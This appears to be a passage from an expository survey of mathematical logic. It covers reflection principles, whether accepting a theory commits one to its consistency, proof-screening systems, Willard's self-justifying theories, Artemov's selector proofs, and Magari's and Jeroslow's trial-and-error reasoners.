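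Unlike the local principles, which deal with one sentence at a time, this one deals with all numbers at once. *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) explains that Feferman used this principle to imitate an infinite rule of inference. Under that rule, a reasoner with a program that supplies a proof of φ(n) for each number n may conclude that φ holds for every number.

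Feferman's proof is hard, and Pakhomov and colleagues give simpler ones. Their first proof has three steps:

1. For any arithmetical sentence φ, they construct a program that computes an ordering L of certain numbers. L has no infinite descending sequence exactly when φ is true. The numbers in L code finite attempts to show that φ is false, and an infinite descent corresponds to an attempt that never breaks down.
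2. PA proves φ from the principle of induction along L: if a property holds of each item in L whenever it holds of all earlier items, then it holds of every item.
3. If the reasoner adds uniform reflection once for each item in L, and then once more, it can prove induction along L, and so φ.

The third step uses Löb's theorem. Pakhomov and colleagues show in PA that if PA proves a general version of the step, then that version is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves it. In the argument itself, if earlier theories prove induction up to each point below b, uniform reflection lets a later theory prove that induction holds up to every such point, and so up to b.

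Feferman's construction used ordinals up to ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov and colleagues show that, with Kleene's names for ordinals, every true arithmetical sentence has a proof at some stage below ω^ω, the first ordinal above ω, ω², ω³ and so on. They also show that no smaller bound works for every such sentence.

The three steps also work for false sentences. PA can verify that L is an ordering, but not in general that L has no infinite descent. If φ is false, L has an infinite descent, and adding uniform reflection along L gives a theory with a false theorem. A reasoner who accepts any ordering the presenter offers can therefore be led to accept any arithmetical sentence. To know that the ordering is safe, the reasoner needs to know that φ is true.

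### Does accepting a theory commit us to its consistency?

These constructions don't settle whether a reasoner should add consistency statements. Many philosophers think it should, because it seems odd to accept a theory while doubting that it is consistent. Walter Dean named this view the implicit commitment thesis in 2014. It holds that anyone who accepts a theory's axioms is thereby committed to statements the axioms do not prove, such as the theory's consistency.

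*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) defends a version of the thesis that concerns certainty. A person is mathematically certain of a statement if they have no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Philosophical worries about whether numbers exist do not count as such grounds, but a test showing only that a number is very probably prime leaves room for mathematical doubt. Brauer claims that anyone who is mathematically certain of a theory, under a description of its axioms that they understand, is in a position to be certain of its local reflection principles.

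His argument is that reasons for doubting a conclusion are also reasons for doubting the premises that imply it. Suppose you are certain of a theory's axioms but doubt that if the theory proves a sentence φ, then φ is true. Then you must think it plausible that the theory proves φ even though φ is false. In that case one of the axioms would be false too, and you have no mathematical grounds for thinking any of them is.

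The argument depends mostly on the claim that if the axioms hold, whatever they prove also holds. By Löb's theorem, a theory with finitely many axioms cannot prove this claim for any sentence φ that it does not already prove. Certainty about the claim has to come from an understanding of what a proof is, which goes beyond the axioms.

The requirement about descriptions matters for Turing's construction. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true and a reasoner accepts every axiom of T_ω. The program e then describes exactly those axioms, but the reasoner doesn't know this. On Brauer's version, the reasoner is not committed to Con(Tₐ), because it doesn't recognise the theory under that description as one it accepts.

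Dean objected that some views of mathematics justify a particular theory and nothing stronger. One of his examples is finitism, which does without completed infinities. William Tait argued that the arithmetic a finitist can accept is exactly primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory. If so, a finitist can accept that theory without having any reason to accept its consistency. Brauer replied that Tait's finitist accepts each axiom but cannot survey the theory as a whole, since that would require the general notion of a function, which the finitist lacks. The finitist then does not accept the whole theory under any description, so the thesis does not apply.

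Dean's other example comes from Daniel Isaacson, who holds that PA contains exactly what we can see to be true from our grasp of the natural numbers. To see that Gödel's sentence is true, we also need to think about proofs and consistency. Brauer concedes part of this, allowing that a very intelligent animal might understand the numbers well enough to accept PA without having any general concept of proof, and that it would have no commitment to PA's consistency. He therefore restricts the thesis to those who have that concept, including people who have learned enough mathematics.

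The defence does not cover everything our reasoner accepts, because a failed search for a contradiction does not give mathematical certainty. Brauer doubts that his argument extends to weaker kinds of justification, because it would then imply that nobody could ever be justified in believing an inconsistent theory. Frege's belief in his axioms before Russell's letter looks like a counterexample. A commitment to the consistency of its beliefs would also be disastrous for the reasoner who believes M.

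### Giving up belief in one's total consistency

Brauer also concludes from his thesis that, for any set of axioms a program can list, we cannot be mathematically certain that the axioms prove all and only the statements we can be certain of. If we were certain of this, we could also be certain that the axioms are consistent. But they would not prove their own consistency, so they would not prove every statement we can be certain of.

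Vladimir Slepnev's forum post *Consistent extrapolated beliefs about math?* starts from a similar tension but resolves it differently. Slepnev believes what ZFC proves about the integers, and he feels that his beliefs about them must be consistent because the integers exist. He resists the conclusion that no formal theory captures his beliefs, partly because it reminds him of claims that no machine can match the human mind. He also distrusts the feeling that the integers exist, since people before Russell could have felt the same about the sets of naive set theory.

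He imagines extending his vague beliefs as far as they would go, and assumes that the result would be a program that prints every sentence about integers that he would accept. If those sentences are consistent, they cannot include the statement that they are consistent, so at some point he would have to give up his belief in their consistency. He proposes to give it up now. He would believe that all his beliefs about the integers follow from some formal theory that he cannot yet identify. He would not believe that they are consistent, but unlike the reasoner who accepts M, he would not believe that they are inconsistent either.

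A commenter replied that Slepnev needed only to believe that a particular part of his beliefs was consistent, as long as that part did not include this very belief. Gödel's theorem does not forbid that, just as it does not stop ZFC from proving Con(PA). Slepnev agreed that this might describe him better. A belief that all his beliefs were consistent would be a complicated sentence containing a code for itself, and he doubted that he had ever held it, even intuitively. He had other beliefs about the integers, and he believed that those were consistent.

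## A reasoner who screens its own proofs for contradictions

A reasoner cannot consistently add an axiom stating that all its beliefs, including that axiom, are consistent. But it can be stricter about what it counts as a belief. Suppose it still derives theorems from PA, but counts a proof only if the proof passes a check meant to keep contradictions out. It can then prove that it will never count a proof of 0 = 1. Visser (1989) studied several such systems in *Peano's Smart Children*. If PA is consistent, they all have exactly the same theorems as PA. They differ in how they check proofs and in what they would do if PA were inconsistent.

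### Rosser's system

We call one PA proof shorter than another if its code number is smaller. In the Rosser system, a proof of A counts if there is no shorter proof of ¬A. Rosser used this comparison in his version of the first incompleteness theorem. If PA is consistent, it never proves both A and ¬A, so every proof counts.

PA can show that no proof of 0 = 1 counts. Pianigiani (2025), in *Second incompleteness theorem*, gives the general argument. If the first proof of 0 ≠ 1 is number 500 in the list, say, it runs as follows:

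1. None of the first 500 proofs ends in 0 = 1. PA can establish this by checking them.
2. Any proof of 0 = 1 therefore comes after number 500, so there is a shorter proof of 0 ≠ 1.
3. So no proof of 0 = 1 counts.

The argument would still work if proof number one million ended in 0 = 1. In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, a post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Heck (2019) points out that Robinson arithmetic proves this kind of consistency even for many inconsistent theories. It does so whenever the first proof of 0 ≠ 1 comes before the first proof of 0 = 1.

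The check could also let a contradiction through if PA were inconsistent. Suppose that PA's first proofs of A, ¬A and ¬¬A came in that order. The proof of A would count because it is shorter than any proof of ¬A, and the proof of ¬A would count because it is shorter than any proof of ¬¬A. Georg Kreisel's variation avoids this by counting a proof only if no two proofs up to that point have contradictory conclusions. If PA were inconsistent, Kreisel's system would stop for good at the first explicit contradiction and have only finitely many theorems.

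### Bernardi and Montagna's system

Visser credits another system to Bernardi and Montagna's *Equivalence relations induced by extensional formulae* (1984). It goes through PA's proofs in order and accepts each conclusion that is consistent, in propositional logic, with those it has already accepted. Propositional logic is the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". It treats a sentence that begins with "every number" or "some number" as a single unit that may be true or false. A truth table shows whether a finite list of sentences is consistent in this sense, so the check always finishes.

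This reasoner applies the consistency rule with a weaker test that a program can run. It considers PA's own theorems in the order in which PA's proofs are numbered.

PA proves that the accepted list is propositionally consistent at every stage, because the system never adds a sentence that would break this consistency. The list therefore never contains both a sentence and its negation. PA also proves that the system accepts 0 ≠ 1, so the system never accepts 0 = 1.

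The second incompleteness theorem doesn't apply, because "the system accepts A" fails one of Löb's three conditions. It meets condition 1, since PA can verify that the system accepts any particular theorem it does accept by running the procedure. It meets condition 2, since PA proves that if the system accepts both A → B and A, it also accepts B. Condition 3 would require PA to prove that whenever the system accepts A, it also accepts the statement "the system accepts A". When the system accepts A, this statement has a proof in PA that reproduces the run, so it will appear on the list of PA's theorems. But the system will reject it if it conflicts with something already accepted, and PA cannot rule out such a conflict without assuming its own consistency.

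Rosser's system meets condition 1 and must fail at least one of the others. Condition 2 could fail because combining a proof of A → B with a proof of A gives a longer proof of B, and PA cannot rule out a shorter proof of ¬B.

### Feferman's system

Solomon Feferman's system screens axioms instead of conclusions. It goes through PA's axioms A₁, A₂, A₃, … in order of their code numbers and allows Aₙ only if A₁, …, Aₙ are consistent together. It accepts a proof only if every axiom used is allowed. Consistency here means that no proof of any length from those axioms reaches a contradiction, so no program can run the test in general.

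PA proves that this system is consistent. Any derivation uses finitely many axioms, all of them among the axioms up to some allowed Aₙ. The system allows Aₙ only if the axioms up to Aₙ are consistent together, so the derivation cannot end in a contradiction.

The system still proves every theorem of PA. PA proves, for each particular n, that A₁, …, Aₙ are consistent. This doesn't contradict the second incompleteness theorem, because the proof for a given n uses axioms beyond Aₙ. Given any particular proof, the reasoner can therefore prove that the proof counts.

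Visser also describes the system as a procedure that backtracks. The reasoner lists PA's proofs one by one. Whenever it meets a proof of a contradiction, it finds the last axiom Aⱼ that the proof uses, crosses out every proof that uses Aⱼ or a later axiom, and skips such proofs from then on. Aⱼ is an earlier axiom each time, so the reasoner backtracks only finitely often. A proof is stable if the reasoner lists it and never crosses it out, and the system's proofs are the stable ones.

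Visser observes that someone who accepts PA but does not know that it is consistent knows of each proof that it is stable, but does not know that all proofs are stable. Given any proof, they can show that the axioms up to the last one it uses are consistent, so the reasoner will never cross it out. But to know that all proofs are stable, they would have to know that the reasoner will never meet a contradiction, which is Con(PA).

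Feferman's system also meets conditions 1 and 2 and fails condition 3. Pianigiani traces the failure to the fact that "this proof counts" is not an existential sentence. It implies that a search for a contradiction among certain axioms will never succeed, and no finite calculation can confirm that. If PA were inconsistent, and A₁, …, Aₘ were the longest consistent initial list of its axioms, Feferman's system would have just these m axioms. If these included enough arithmetic, they could not prove their own consistency, by the second incompleteness theorem, so the system could use Aₘ but could not prove that Aₘ was allowed.

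### If PA is consistent

If PA is consistent, screening removes nothing. It doesn't protect a reasoner from false beliefs, because every false theorem of a consistent theory passes the check. For example, the misled reasoner, whose theory M is PA + ¬Con(PA), can apply Rosser's check to M. It keeps all its false beliefs, including the belief that its own axioms prove 0 = 1, and also believes that the check will reject every proof of 0 = 1.

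The reasoner also cannot prove that screening removes nothing. If PA proved that every theorem of PA has a proof that counts, it would also prove that 0 = 1 is not a theorem of PA, because it already proves that no proof of 0 = 1 counts. That is Con(PA), which PA does not prove. Screening therefore lets the reasoner prove that its system is consistent, which a reasoner working directly from PA cannot do, but it no longer knows whether the system contains all of PA.

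### If PA were inconsistent

Few mathematicians take this possibility seriously, but some distinguished ones have. In *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, Chow recalls a 2010 lecture in which the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky said he seriously suspected that someone might one day find a contradiction in PA. About a year later, the Princeton mathematician Edward Nelson announced that he had found one, but soon withdrew the claim.

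If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so Bernardi and Montagna's system would meet every sentence and its negation. It would accept one of each pair. To see why, suppose it rejects A. The sentences it has accepted by then imply ¬A, so ¬A is consistent with them and with everything the system accepts later. If the system has not yet met ¬A, it will accept ¬A when it does. If it met ¬A earlier, it must have accepted it, because it would have rejected ¬A only if the sentences already accepted implied A, and in that case it would not have rejected A.

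Which of the two the system accepts can depend on the order of the proofs. Suppose that P and Q are programs and that three of the conclusions are:

- P halts.
- If P halts, then Q halts.
- Q never halts.

Any two of these are consistent in propositional logic, but all three together are not. If nothing accepted earlier bears on P or Q, two possible orders give these results:

| Order of the proofs | Rejects | Goes on to accept |
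|---|---|---|
| P halts; if P halts, then Q halts; Q never halts | Q never halts | Q halts |
| Q never halts; if P halts, then Q halts; P halts | P halts | P never halts |

With one order the reasoner ends up believing that both programs halt, and with the other that neither does. At least one of these beliefs is wrong about what a computer would do. The reasoner followed the same procedure on the same theorems in both cases, and PA's certificate that the system is consistent would hold for either order.

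The same problem affects the sentence ¬Con(PA), which would be true in this situation. Visser sees no reason why the system should accept it rather than Con(PA), unless one makes assumptions about the order of PA's proofs. He therefore modifies the system so that it rejects any conclusion that, together with those already accepted, would imply Con(PA) in propositional logic. If PA is consistent, this changes nothing, since PA does not prove Con(PA) anyway. If PA is inconsistent, the system now accepts ¬Con(PA) whatever the order of the proofs. But Visser has simply built the right answer to this one question into the procedure, and the system's other answers still depend on the order.

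The certificate also covers only contradictions that propositional logic can detect. Visser shows in PA that if PA is inconsistent, the accepted sentences imply a contradiction in ordinary logic. Let G be a sentence for which PA proves

G ↔ "the system does not accept G".

The system would accept either G or ¬G. If it accepted G, a calculation would confirm that it had, which would refute G. If it accepted ¬G, a calculation would confirm that too, and G would follow because the system never accepts both. The accepted sentences include the arithmetic needed for these calculations, so they would imply both G and ¬G. The reasoner would then have contradictory beliefs and a correct proof that those beliefs are consistent in a weaker sense.

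Feferman's system would do better here. Its theorems would be consistent in ordinary logic, because it would keep only the axioms before the first one that causes a contradiction. But it would also discard every later axiom, however harmless, so which axioms survived would depend on their numbering. At any given time, the reasoner would also not know whether it was about to cross out a proof it was relying on.

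Visser's main system combines the two approaches. It goes through PA's theorems in order, as Bernardi and Montagna's does, but tests each one for consistency in ordinary logic, so it applies the ideal consistency rule to them. If PA were inconsistent, its theorems would include every sentence of the language, and the system would carry out Lindenbaum's construction in the order of PA's proofs. The result would be a consistent theory that decides every question, with answers that depend on that order.

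A result of Feferman's explains why none of these systems has every advantage. The second incompleteness theorem applies to any system whose theorems a program can list, if PA proves that the system is consistent and follows all the rules of ordinary logic. Rosser's system and Bernardi and Montagna's don't meet the condition about rules, and no program can list the theorems of Feferman's system without ever having to take one back.

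### Willard's self-justifying theories

The logician Dan Willard weakened the arithmetic instead of screening the proofs. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard, 2011) surveys what he calls self-justifying theories, which are consistent and have an axiom stating their own consistency.

Adding such an axiom to PA leads to a contradiction by Gödel's argument, which relies on condition 3: if a proof exists, so does a further proof that checks it. The further proof has a much larger code number. Some of Willard's theories prove that any two numbers have a sum but not that any two have a product. Roughly speaking, they cannot prove that numbers large enough to code the further proofs exist, so Gödel's argument fails for them.

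The declaration of consistency in these theories covers only restricted kinds of proof, such as semantic tableaux. A tableau proof breaks a statement into its parts in search of a counterexample, without first proving lemmas to use later. This restriction matters because mathematicians use lemmas all the time, and it is hard to remove. Willard cites combined work by Pudlák, Solovay, Nelson, and Wilkie and Paris, which shows that natural theories cannot prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs even if all they assume about the size of the numbers is that every number has a successor. Multiplication is no easier to restore, since a paper listed in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013) extends the second incompleteness theorem for tableau proofs to Robinson arithmetic, in which any two numbers have a product.

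Willard's axiom covers every tableau proof, not just those that pass a check, so unlike the certificates for screened systems, it would be false if the theory were inconsistent in the relevant sense. But an inconsistent theory can also contain an axiom of this kind, as PA + C does. Willard's definition therefore separately requires the theory to be consistent. We have to establish that from outside the theory, and a reasoner who already doubts its other axioms has no reason to trust this one.

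### Artemov's claim that PA proves its own consistency

Sergei Artemov leaves PA as it is but disputes what a proof of consistency has to prove. He first made his case in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) and developed it in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024). Let C(n) be the statement that n is not the code of a PA-proof of 0 = 1. Con(PA) is the single sentence "for every x, C(x)". Artemov argues that for Hilbert consistency was instead the infinite series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, which logicians call a scheme. To prove the scheme in PA, he asks for two things, which together he calls a selector proof:

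1. A program that, given any n, outputs a PA-proof of C(n).
2. A PA-proof that the program succeeds for every n.

The theory T_ω from the previous section, which adds to PA the consistency statements for all the finite stages, gives a simple example. A program can take any derivation in T_ω and find a stage Tₙ that contains all the axioms the derivation uses. Con(Tₙ) is an axiom of T_ω, and it implies that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. T_ω can verify that this method works for every derivation, although it does not prove Con(T_ω).

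PA has no such axioms, so the program for PA uses definitions of truth. For each level of complexity, there is a formula that defines truth for sentences up to that level, although by Tarski's theorem no single formula defines truth for all of arithmetic. Given a derivation, the program works out how complex its sentences are and chooses a formula that covers them. It then writes a PA-proof that every line of the derivation is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, the derivation does not end in it. PA can prove that the program always succeeds.

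Artemov's *Provability of Consistency* (2026) accepts the second incompleteness theorem but rejects its usual reading, that no theory can prove its own consistency. PA proves that for every n it has a proof of C(n), but to conclude that C(n) holds for every n, it would also have to prove that its proofs of these statements are sound, which Löb's theorem rules out. Visser's reasoner is in the same position, and knows of each proof that it is stable but not that all are. Yong Cheng's survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) holds that Artemov has vindicated Hilbert's programme to some extent.

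Others disagreed on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, replied that logicians had long known similar results, such as that for each particular finite set of ZF's axioms, ZF proves that the set has a model. In a later post on the provability of consistency, he objected to the principle that a scheme is provable by Hilbert's elementary methods whenever each of its instances is. If someone proved Goldbach's conjecture by any means, we would know that each instance has an elementary proof, since it is enough to find two primes with the required sum. The principle would then imply that the conjecture itself has an elementary proof. The second part of a selector proof answers this objection because, as Heck notes, the truth of a conjecture of this kind does not guarantee that PA can prove that PA proves every instance.

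Heck objected, more damagingly, that this kind of consistency is too easy to prove. Take any theory T that contains Robinson arithmetic, and any number n. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including the statement that n is not a T-proof of 0 = 1. If T is consistent, that statement is true, and T can prove it by calculation. A weak part of PA can carry out this argument, so it proves this kind of consistency for every such theory, including the inconsistent theory PA + 0 = 1. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner 2026) gives an explicit program for constructing these T-proofs. If n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, the program writes out the calculation that shows this. If n does code one, the program extends that proof to a proof that n is not one.

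Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows exactly how much a selector proof establishes. PA has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W if and only if

PA ⊢ Con(PA) → Con(W).

He credits this result to Aleksandar Ignjatović. The condition holds trivially when W is PA itself, since it is then the statement that if PA is consistent, PA is consistent. It fails when W is PA + Con(PA), because otherwise PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency, contrary to the second incompleteness theorem. Selector proofs are therefore useful for showing that one theory is consistent if another is, and logicians have used them this way.

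Artemov agrees that a program like Grobner's proves nothing of interest. Besides the two formal parts, he requires that the selector proof come from a sound informal argument that no derivation ends in 0 = 1. His own program meets this requirement, unlike Grobner's. He adds that defenders of the usual view also rely on informal judgement when they reject Rosser's version of consistency, which PA proves, on the grounds that it isn't what we mean by the word.

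The comparison with Rosser is fair, but the reply depends mostly on the informal argument. That argument takes each derivation in turn and shows that all its lines are true, using induction for sentences of any complexity. Someone who suspects that PA is inconsistent is likely to suspect those uses of induction too, because trusting them would leave little reason to doubt Con(PA).

The scheme, unlike the single sentence Con(PA), adds nothing to the beliefs of a reasoner who follows the consistency rule, because PA already proves every instance C(n). A reasoner who has Artemov's proof, or a certificate from any of Visser's systems, will therefore still accept ¬Con(PA) if the presenter offers it before Con(PA).

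## A reasoner who withdraws axioms when a contradiction appears

A presenter can get a reasoner who uses the practical consistency rule to accept statements whose contradiction takes too long to find. If the reasoner keeps searching, it will eventually derive the contradiction and have to withdraw at least one axiom. The logician Roberto Magari described a procedure for doing this in 1974. He wanted to model a mathematician, or a whole mathematical community, who develops a theory by trial and error instead of deducing everything from axioms fixed at the start. In *Trial and Error Mathematics* (2018), Amidei, Andrews and colleagues study his procedure and two variants.

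### Magari's dialectical systems

Magari called his procedure a dialectical system. It has three parts:

- A deduction operator H, which takes a set X of statements to everything that follows from it. For a reasoner who starts with PA, H(X) contains the theorems of PA + X.
- A proposing function f, which is a program that lists every statement exactly once as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. This is the presenter.
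- A symbol c for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1.

The reasoner can only work out H(X) bit by bit, so at any stage it has found finitely many consequences. It begins by holding f₀. At each later stage it checks whether it has derived c from the statements it holds. If it hasn't, it takes the next statement on the list and holds that too. If it has, it does the following:

1. It finds the shortest initial part of the list from which it has derived c, counting only the statements it still holds.
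2. It drops the last statement in that part and keeps the earlier ones.
3. It clears away everything it proposed later, and starts proposing again from the next statement on the list.

Suppose the reasoner starts from ZFC and the first three proposals are CH, PFA and Con(ZFC), in that order or with the first two swapped. CH contradicts PFA, but each of them is compatible with Con(ZFC) (we assume that ZFC + PFA is consistent). If the reasoner finds the contradiction just after it has proposed all three, it holds these statements at each stage:

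| Stage | CH first | PFA first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | CH | PFA |
| 1 | CH, PFA | PFA, CH |
| 2 | CH, PFA, Con(ZFC) | PFA, CH, Con(ZFC) |
| 3 | CH, Con(ZFC) | PFA, Con(ZFC) |

At stage 3 the reasoner drops the second proposal, clears Con(ZFC) and proposes it again. It never drops any of the statements in the last row, because they do not contradict each other.

Clearing the later proposals is sometimes necessary, although it looks wasteful here. Suppose V = L replaces Con(ZFC) in the first ordering. V = L implies CH and so contradicts PFA. The reasoner may notice this contradiction first and drop V = L. When it later discovers that CH also contradicts PFA, it drops PFA. PFA was its only reason for rejecting V = L, so it has to consider V = L again.

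If the starting axioms are inconsistent, the reasoner eventually derives c from them alone. From then on it goes back to f₀ at every stage and never settles on anything.

### Order matters and speed does not

The final theses are the statements that belong to the reasoner's beliefs from some stage on. Suppose the starting axioms are consistent. If f₀ contradicts them, the reasoner eventually drops f₀ for good, and otherwise it never drops it. Once f₀ has settled, the same is true of f₁, except that f₁ must also be consistent with f₀ if the reasoner kept f₀. In general, let L(x) be the set of proposals before f_x that the reasoner finally keeps. Then

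f_x is a final thesis ↔ c is not in H(L(x) ∪ {f_x}).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on how long the reasoner takes to find a contradiction. In the example, if the reasoner had found the clash between CH and PFA at stage 2, before it proposed Con(ZFC), it would still have ended up with the same beliefs.

The right-hand side is also the ideal consistency rule. No program can apply that rule, but a program that can withdraw axioms reaches the same result in the long run. With classical logic, the result is a completion that depends on the order of the proposals, as in Lindenbaum's construction.

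A set is limit-computable if a program can answer whether each item belongs to it, revising each answer only finitely many times and ending with the right one. The final theses are limit-computable, and we can also limit the number of withdrawals. We can represent the first n proposals, in order, as a binary number, with a 0 for each proposal the reasoner has dropped and a 1 for each it holds or has yet to consider. Each contradiction among these proposals changes a 1 to a 0 and leaves the earlier digits unchanged, so the number gets smaller. In the example it went from 111 to 101. The number can fall at most 2ⁿ − 1 times, so the reasoner will find at most 1,023 contradictions among the first ten proposals.

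Philosophers have suggested better ways to choose what to give up. In the best-known theory of belief revision, due to Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, an agent whose beliefs conflict gives up the least entrenched one. Gärdenfors and Makinson connect entrenchment with explanatory power, so that people are slower to abandon a law of nature than an accidental regularity. Magari's reasoner has no such measure and gives up the most recent of the conflicting proposals. As Amidei and colleagues point out, a proposal's place on the list therefore serves as its entrenchment. A set theorist choosing between CH and PFA can consider which has the better consequences, but this reasoner would keep whichever was proposed first.

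### Replacing an axiom instead of dropping it

Mathematicians often repair a failed conjecture. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, whose view of mathematics motivated Magari, described an imaginary class discussing Euler's conjecture that every polyhedron with V vertices, E edges and F faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. A solid shaped like a picture frame is a counterexample, because its V − E + F is 0. One repair is to restrict the conjecture to convex polyhedra.

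Amidei and colleagues describe two variants with a revising function, which assigns each statement a replacement. Repeated replacement never produces the same statement twice. In a p-dialectical system, the reasoner replaces the proposal that Magari's reasoner would have dropped and clears the later ones. A q-dialectical system has a second symbol for a problem that may be less serious than a contradiction, such as a counterexample. The reasoner drops a proposal that leads to a contradiction and replaces one that leads to the other kind of problem.

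In p-dialectical systems, the final theses still do not depend on how fast the reasoner finds contradictions. In q-dialectical systems they can, because a proposal may lead to both a contradiction and the other kind of problem. If the reasoner finds the contradiction first, it drops the proposal, but if it finds the other problem first, it replaces the proposal with another, which may remain among the final theses.

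The reasoner can also get stuck replacing axioms, because a presenter who chooses the replacements can follow one bad axiom with another for ever. Each time, the reasoner discards all later proposals, so it never settles on any of them except those that follow from its earlier beliefs. Amidei and colleagues call a system loopless if this endless replacement never happens. They show that, with classical logic, the final theses of any consistent loopless system of any of the three kinds form a completion.

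They also compare which completions the three kinds of system can produce. With classical logic, q-dialectical systems produce the same completions as Magari's. A completion decides every sentence, including the one that serves as the second symbol, so the reasoner eventually settles on that sentence's negation. After that, any proposal that leads to the second symbol also leads to a contradiction. If the reasoner draws such conclusions promptly, it drops the proposal instead of replacing it, and never replaces anything again.

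p-dialectical systems can do more. Amidei and colleagues construct one whose final theses are a completion of PA that none of Magari's systems can produce. They use the fact that, for any system of Magari's, a program can compute a limit on the number of changes of mind about each sentence. There is a list V₀, V₁, V₂, … of all the sets with this property, together with a program that guesses what belongs to each. For each set Vₑ, the construction puts two new sentences on the reasoner's list, y and then x, chosen so that PA and the sentences used earlier do not decide them. It then makes sure that the reasoner ends up disagreeing with Vₑ about x:

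1. The reasoner holds y and x for as long as the program guesses that x is not in Vₑ.
2. If the guess changes, the construction adds the axiom "not both y and x" to the theory from which the reasoner makes its deductions. The reasoner keeps y, which came first, and gives up x.
3. If the guess changes back, the construction adds the axiom ¬y. The reasoner replaces y with a new sentence y′, which doesn't conflict with x, and accepts x again.
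4. If the guess changes once more, the construction repeats step 2 with y′ in place of y.

The guesses eventually stop changing, and then x is a final thesis exactly when it is not in Vₑ. Magari's reasoner would have dropped y at step 3 without replacing it, so nothing would have excluded x the next time. Replacement therefore lets the reasoner change its mind more often than any computable bound allows. But its final theses are still limit-computable, so some of them are false.

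### A false belief that the reasoner never withdraws

Withdrawing axioms protects the reasoner only from contradictions. If the first proposal is ¬Con(PA), a reasoner who starts with PA accepts it and never withdraws it, because no contradiction ever appears. A better list of proposals would not prevent every false belief. The reasoner's final theses form a limit-computable set, which a formula of arithmetic can define, so by Tarski's theorem at least one of them is false, as it was for the ideal reasoner.

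Every limit-computable completion of PA contains a false existential sentence, which states that some program halts when it actually runs forever. Tarski's theorem is not enough to prove this, because it puts no limit on how complicated the false sentence is, and the sentence might be too abstract for any calculation to depend on it. The proof that there is a false existential sentence begins with two sets that no limit-computable set can separate.

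Any program can act as a guesser. We give it a number n and let it run, and it may print "yes" or "no" any number of times. Its current guess about n is the last of these words that it printed, or "no" if it has printed neither. Let Y be the set of programs that settle on "yes" when run on their own code numbers, and N the set of those that settle on "no". Programs that keep changing their guess belong to neither set.

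Suppose that some limit-computable set D contains everything in Y and nothing in N. Some program then makes guesses about D that always settle on the right answer. Let d be a program that makes the opposite guesses, and run it on its own code:

- If d is in D, its guesses settle on "no". It is then in N, so it is not in D.
- If d is not in D, its guesses settle on "yes". It is then in Y, so it is in D.

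Both cases are contradictory, so no such D exists.

Suppose C is a limit-computable completion of PA that contains every true universal sentence. For each program e, let σₑ be the sentence "from some step on, e always guesses yes when run on its own code".

1. If e is in Y, its guess is "yes" at every step from some step k on. The sentence that says this about that particular k is universal and true, so C contains it. σₑ follows, so C contains σₑ.
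2. If e is in N, its guess is "no" at every step from some step k on. C contains that universal sentence too. PA proves that the guess cannot be both "yes" and "no" at the same step, so C contains ¬σₑ. Since C is consistent, it does not contain σₑ.

The set of all e for which C contains σₑ therefore contains everything in Y and nothing in N. It is also limit-computable, since a program that guesses what C contains can guess whether C contains σₑ. We have just seen that no such set exists, so C must lack some true universal sentence. Because C decides every sentence, it contains that sentence's negation, which is a false existential sentence.

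Even if the presenter always lists a universal sentence before its negation, earlier proposals can together exclude a true universal sentence, as CH and D excluded Con(ZFC) in the three-statement example.

### Jeroslow's experimental logics

Only the last step of the proof used the fact that C decides every sentence. The other steps apply to any consistent, limit-computable theory that contains PA and everything that follows from its own theorems, so every such theory fails to prove some true universal sentence. Jeroslow's *Experimental logics and Δ⁰₂-theories* (1975) introduced a general framework for such theories. Hájek's *Experimental logics and Π⁰₃ theories* (1977) describes experimental logics as models of human reasoning by trial and error, in which mechanical events cause the reasoner to delete some axioms and accept new ones.

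Godziszewski's *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge* defines an experimental logic as a program that decides, for each time t, whether the reasoner at t accepts y as a justification of the sentence φ. A sentence is recurring if the reasoner keeps accepting it at later and later times, perhaps with different justifications. It is stable if, from some time on, the reasoner always accepts the same justification for it. The theorems of the logic are its recurring sentences, and the logic is convergent if all of them are stable. The sets of theorems of convergent logics are exactly the limit-computable sets. Unlike Jeroslow's definition, Magari's systems specify how the reasoner makes its revisions.

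Godziszewski proves Jeroslow's incompleteness theorem with Gödel's method. Let φ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "φ is not recurring". There are two cases, which we can put like this:

- φ is not a theorem. Then it is not recurring, so φ is true and the logic does not prove it.
- φ is a theorem. Then the logic also proves that φ is not recurring. But the logic is convergent, so "φ is stable" is true. The logic cannot prove this sentence without contradicting itself.

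In both cases, the logic fails to prove a true sentence that has roughly the form "from some time on, something always holds". If we fill in the actual time (and, in the second case, the actual justification), we get a true universal sentence. The logic doesn't prove this sentence either, because it would then also prove the original. In the second case, the reasoner permanently believes φ and also permanently believes that it will eventually stop accepting φ.

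A reasoner can avoid Jeroslow's conclusion if it gives up convergence. Suppose it accepts every universal sentence it sees and withdraws one only when it finds a counterexample. A program can do this, and it will change its mind at most once about each sentence and end up with exactly the true ones, in whatever order the presenter shows them. But suppose the reasoner also believes whatever it can derive from PA and the universal sentences it currently holds. If this logic were convergent, its theorems would include every true universal sentence, contrary to Jeroslow's theorem. So there is some sentence that the reasoner derives infinitely many times, each time from at least one universal sentence that it later withdraws.

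Godziszewski applies these results to human mathematical knowledge. He assumes that the human mind is a computing device, and proposes that mathematical knowledge extends exactly as far as what a program can learn by settling on the right answers. He then shows that adding to PA only the universal sentences it leaves undecided produces a theory whose consequences are not limit-computable. These sentences are all true, and PA already proves every other true universal sentence, so this theory is the same as PA with all true universal sentences. He concludes that undecidable sentences are not learnable in his sense and that this explains why we find them difficult.

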